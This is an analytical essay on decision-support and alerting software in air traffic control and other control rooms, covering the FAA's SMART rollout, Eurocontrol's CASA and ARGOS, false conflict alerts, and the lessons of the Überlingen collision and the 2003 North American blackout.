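Planning still affects the controller's work. Among n aircraft there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could come into conflict. A sector with 20 aircraft has 190 pairs, and one with 18 has 153, so removing a tenth of the aircraft removes about a fifth of the pairs. Adding aircraft also increases the number of pairs disproportionately. If SMART overestimates what a sector can handle, or reroutes flights into a busy neighbouring one, a controller there could have more traffic than expected. The immediate effect of bad planning advice is usually delay, but it can also create an indirect safety risk by overloading controllers.

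### What the first weeks showed

The FAA first extended SMART to centres in Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami, then announced on 10 November 2026 that it was expanding the tool to all 22 en-route centres. The agency reported that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights in the Washington area, saving each flight an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel.

The reported savings total 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons of fuel over 50 days, from fewer than four rerouted flights a day. The figures are plausible, but they come from the FAA, which bought the system, and they cover only the rerouted flights. To judge the advice, an outsider would also need to know how many recommendations managers rejected, how the FAA estimated how long each flight would otherwise have taken, and whether the reroutes delayed other flights. The FAA gave one example, a shorter route for a cargo flight to Dallas-Fort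 Worth, but didn't identify the flight.

The FAA could have introduced SMART in stages and compared delays at the centres using it with delays at similar centres still waiting for it, allowing for the weather. Once every centre has the system, the FAA would have to withhold its recommendations on randomly chosen days to learn as much.

Air Space Intelligence's record is even harder to interpret. According to FLYING, the company claims that its earlier product, Flyways, manages more than 40% of American air traffic. A company can reach such a figure by counting every flight by airlines that use its software, including flights the software didn't change. The claim is evidence that airlines want the product, but it doesn't show whether the advice is good.

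### The argument over testing

More than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA on 9 October to suspend SMART until it had answered questions about safety evaluations, training and oversight. They also wanted details of a planned 90-day evaluation and of the standards SMART had to meet before nationwide use (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*). If the 90 days began at the launch, they would end on 20 December, about 40 days after the FAA announced the nationwide expansion. The announcement did not address the questions on testing and training, and House Democrats were still asking for those details two weeks later (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*).

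The agency argues in its defence that people remain in charge and that better tools lead to better decisions. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford made the second point in a Reuters interview quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool*. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that Representative Don Beyer, a sceptic, said a conversation with Bedford had eased some of his worries. In mid-September, eight weeks before the nationwide expansion, Duffy had promised that AI would make "a slow roll into the airspace" (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*).

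The International Federation of Airworthiness contrasts SMART with ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, which went through 15 years of research, regulatory work and technical verification. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because ACAS X tells pilots what to do in the last seconds before a possible collision, whereas several people can stop a bad recommendation from SMART. But the federation also asks which functions to automate, how much authority to give them and how they can fail. Those questions apply to a planning tool too, and having a person make the final decision does not settle them. The local manager needs some way to recognise bad advice, and the FAA's fact sheet does not cover what reasons the manager sees for a recommendation. Specialists in Washington and the local manager may also each rely on the other to catch mistakes.

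*Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) reports that other critics think SMART will not solve the bigger problems in American air traffic control. This objection is about priorities, and it could hold even if SMART works well.

### Why staff trust CASA

European flow managers have worked for years with Computer Assisted Slot Allocation (CASA), a program run by Eurocontrol whose calculations they can't see. CASA assigns delays when a sector or airport can't take all the flights planned to use it. Valle and colleagues reported in 2022 that the Spanish flow managers in the TAPAS trials called it a "black box" but trusted it because it solved the imbalances between demand and capacity.

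The basic rule is simple and public, even though the staff don't see each calculation. Flights get slots in the order in which they would have reached the restricted area without the restriction. Suppose a sector can accept 30 flights an hour, or one every two minutes, and four flights expect to arrive almost together:

| Flight | Expected arrival | Slot | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00 | 10:00 | None |
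| 2 | 10:01 | 10:02 | 1 minute |
| 3 | 10:02 | 10:04 | 2 minutes |
| 4 | 10:03 | 10:06 | 3 minutes |

The real program also has to handle late changes, cancellations and flights affected by several restrictions. Still, a flow manager knows its purpose and can see within hours whether the overload has gone. Staff see many results, and a poor one normally delays some flights by a few minutes.

The managers wanted the same assurance from the TAPAS adviser, asking for guarantees that it would not favour particular airlines or countries. They were willing to accept its unfamiliar way of solving all the overloads together if the "game rules" were fair. They also thought a more automated version could work without much explanation, because continued use would build trust. A drawback was that they had to implement all of a solution or none of it.

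CASA is good evidence that operators can come to trust an opaque system, though the evidence comes from a small group's comments and doesn't establish that their trust is always well placed. CASA is a poor model for an adviser that proposes turns. Controllers would come to trust such an adviser in the same way, through its daily success, but its dangerous errors could be too rare for them to learn from.

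### ARGOS is still a prototype

Eurocontrol's ARGOS, the prototype that Carvell and colleagues consider closest to automating controllers' decisions, was not yet in operation in January 2026, so there was no evidence of how it performs in service.

Carvell and colleagues blame much of the slow progress on research that simplifies air traffic control to suit the chosen technology. This is a persuasive explanation for the lack of learned systems in control rooms, but less so for ARGOS's slow progress, since ARGOS uses conventional rules of thumb. Proving a system safe and persuading controllers to accept it probably take time whatever the method.

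In 2024, Eurocontrol's Maastricht centre introduced a solution space display that doesn't recommend a turn, so a busy controller can't simply accept one without thinking.

Before ARGOS or any similar system gives live advice, a centre could run it on live traffic without showing controllers its proposals, and have instructors judge them. This would reveal many unsafe or impractical proposals at no risk to traffic. However, like tests on recorded traffic, it would not show how the system handles situations that its own earlier decisions would have created.

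### How controllers respond to real alerts

Conflict alerts have been in service far longer than advisers and provide rare field data on how controllers treat an unreliable aid. The usual fear is a "cry wolf" effect, in which frequent false alarms lead people to ignore true ones or respond late.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues looked for this effect in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009). They analysed radar tracks around 495 alerts at American en-route centres to see which alerts were true and what the controllers did. About 45% of the alerts were false, and the share varied from 28% to 58% between centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but they showed no sign of ignoring true ones and did not respond more slowly. Often they had changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded.

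These results are more reassuring than the experiments with unreliable aids, probably because the controllers did not depend on the alerts. They were already watching the traffic and had usually found the conflict themselves, so the alert was a second check, and not responding to a false one was a correct decision. If an adviser took over the search for conflicts and solutions, controllers might lose the knowledge that let them tell true alerts from false ones.

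The study also found that when the geometry of a conflict was hard to picture, controllers depended more on the alert but complied with it less. An adviser could help most in these cases, but they are also where the controller is least able to check its advice. The data come from normal operations at a limited number of centres, so they can't rule out a small cry-wolf effect or show what happens in the rarest emergencies.

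False alarms can do harm even if controllers respond well, because somebody may turn the system off. Before a Korean Air jet crashed on approach to Guam in 1997, killing 228 people, the FAA had restricted the local low-altitude warning system to reduce nuisance alarms. American accident investigators listed this restriction among the contributing factors. Measuring only how operators respond to alarms would miss this problem, so a centre should also record which functions staff have disabled and why.

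### Advisers on grids, railways and in nuclear plants

Other control rooms have used advisory software for decades, most of it conventional. American grid operators run programs that calculate the cheapest combination of power station outputs that would keep the lines within their limits even if any one major line failed. The programs repeat this calculation every few minutes. At PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, a dispatcher approves the solution before it goes out. The French reactors at Chooz and Civaux have had computerised procedures since they started up in the 1990s. Swiss Federal Railways sends train drivers recommended speeds so that they don't have to stop at red signals.

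The nuclear industry has adopted generative AI more cautiously. In 2024, the Diablo Canyon plant in California announced that it would use the technology to search technical documents, a much more limited role than proposing actions to the control room crew.

In all these cases, automatic protection guards against the worst outcome whatever the software recommends. The grid has relays, the reactor has shutdown systems and the railway has signalling. An en-route controller has less protection, with a conflict alert and then the systems on board the aircraft. A good record on a railway is therefore weak evidence that similar advice would be safe in en-route control.

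### Überlingen, 2002

Those last protections failed to work together on the night of 1 July 2002, when a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The aircraft were crossing at the same level under the control of the Zurich centre, and all 71 people on board died. The German accident investigation bureau, the BFU, published its report in 2004.

One controller at the Zurich centre was working two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice the centre's managers had tolerated for years. Technicians were working on the computer system, which was running in a reduced mode without the visual conflict alert. The written notice about the work had not explained these effects. The main telephone system was also out of service, and its backup had failed. A controller at the neighbouring Karlsruhe centre, whose own alert was working, tried repeatedly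 to ring Zurich but could not get through.

The Zurich controller noticed the conflict late. The final 43 seconds went as follows:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
| 32 | An audible conflict alert sounds in Zurich, and nobody there hears it |
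| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 0 | The aircraft collide, both having descended |

The Tupolev crew followed the controller, and the Boeing crew followed TCAS. The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed the same source, whichever it was. The BFU found that the international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization later stated explicitly that pilots must follow TCAS even when the controller tells them to do the opposite.

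An adviser for controllers would add another source of instructions, so its designers have to decide in advance which source takes priority. Suppose aircraft A and B come close enough to trigger TCAS, and A's pilots receive an instruction to climb. An adviser without this information might still recommend that A descend. The adviser should withdraw all advisories for both aircraft as soon as a pilot reports a TCAS instruction or a data link shows one. Better explanations of its advice would not help, because nobody has time to compare two sets of reasons in the last half-minute before a possible collision.

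A second design lesson from the reduced mode is that controllers need to see on the working display which functions are missing. The centre may also need to add staff or limit traffic until those functions return. A notice read at the start of the shift is easy to forget, and the one at Zurich lacked the necessary information.

It is harder to say how much each failure contributed. If a colleague had been at the second workstation, the controller might have seen the conflict in time without an alert. The audible alert came after he had told the Tupolev to descend, so hearing it might have made no difference. The investigators could reliably establish the sequence of events, but one accident can't show how often a missing alert leads to a collision or how well a better display would have worked.

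### The North American blackout, 2003

On 14 August 2003, a power failure cut off about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. It began in Ohio, in the area of the utility FirstEnergy. For most of an hour and a half, FirstEnergy's operators did not know that their alarm software had stopped. A joint American and Canadian task force published its final report in April 2004.

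The alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14. It produced no more alarms and gave no sign that it had failed. At 14:41 its main server also failed, and a backup took over automatically. But the backup inherited the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. The system paged the computer staff, who restarted the server at about 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem, but did not check with the operators that the alarms were working.

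Meanwhile, three major lines sagged into trees and failed at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41, but the operators saw no alarms. Other companies telephoned to ask about problems on the lines, but the operators saw little on their screens to make them believe the callers. No operator told the computer staff that the alarms had failed until 15:42. The loss of another line shortly before 16:06 set off the cascade. The task force concluded that the operators could have prevented the cascade by cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then.

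This was automation bias, but the operators were not careless in the ordinary sense, because a screen without alarms looks the same whether conditions are normal or the software has failed. A conflict adviser has the same problem. If no advisory appears for aircraft A and B, the controller can't tell whether the software has found no conflict, has found one it can't solve, or has stopped checking.

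The display should distinguish these three states. One way is to have a separate program feed the adviser an artificial conflict every minute and check that it produces the right warning, without showing the warning to the controller. The screen shows the time of the last successful test and changes visibly if one is missed. At FirstEnergy, such a test would have revealed the failure by about 14:16, nearly 50 minutes before the first of the three lines was lost. The test has to run outside the software it monitors, or both may stall together. It also has to alert the operators as well as the technicians.

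A second tool failed the same day, at the regional coordinator, MISO. It estimated the state of the whole network and calculated what would happen if another line failed. An analyst switched off its automatic runs to fix a data problem and forgot to switch them on again. For much of the afternoon, the organisation best placed to warn FirstEnergy also lacked a working picture of the network. Having two organisations watch the same network offers less protection than it seems to when neither can tell that the other's software is out of action.

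The task force also blamed overgrown trees, poor planning and weak training, so working alarms would not necessarily have prevented the blackout. The operators would still have had to recognise the danger and decide to cut off many customers. Investigators write such reports only about failures that ended badly, and an alarm failure noticed after two minutes rarely leaves a public record. To find out how common silent failures are and how quickly operators detect them, a control room would have to log every one, including harmless ones.
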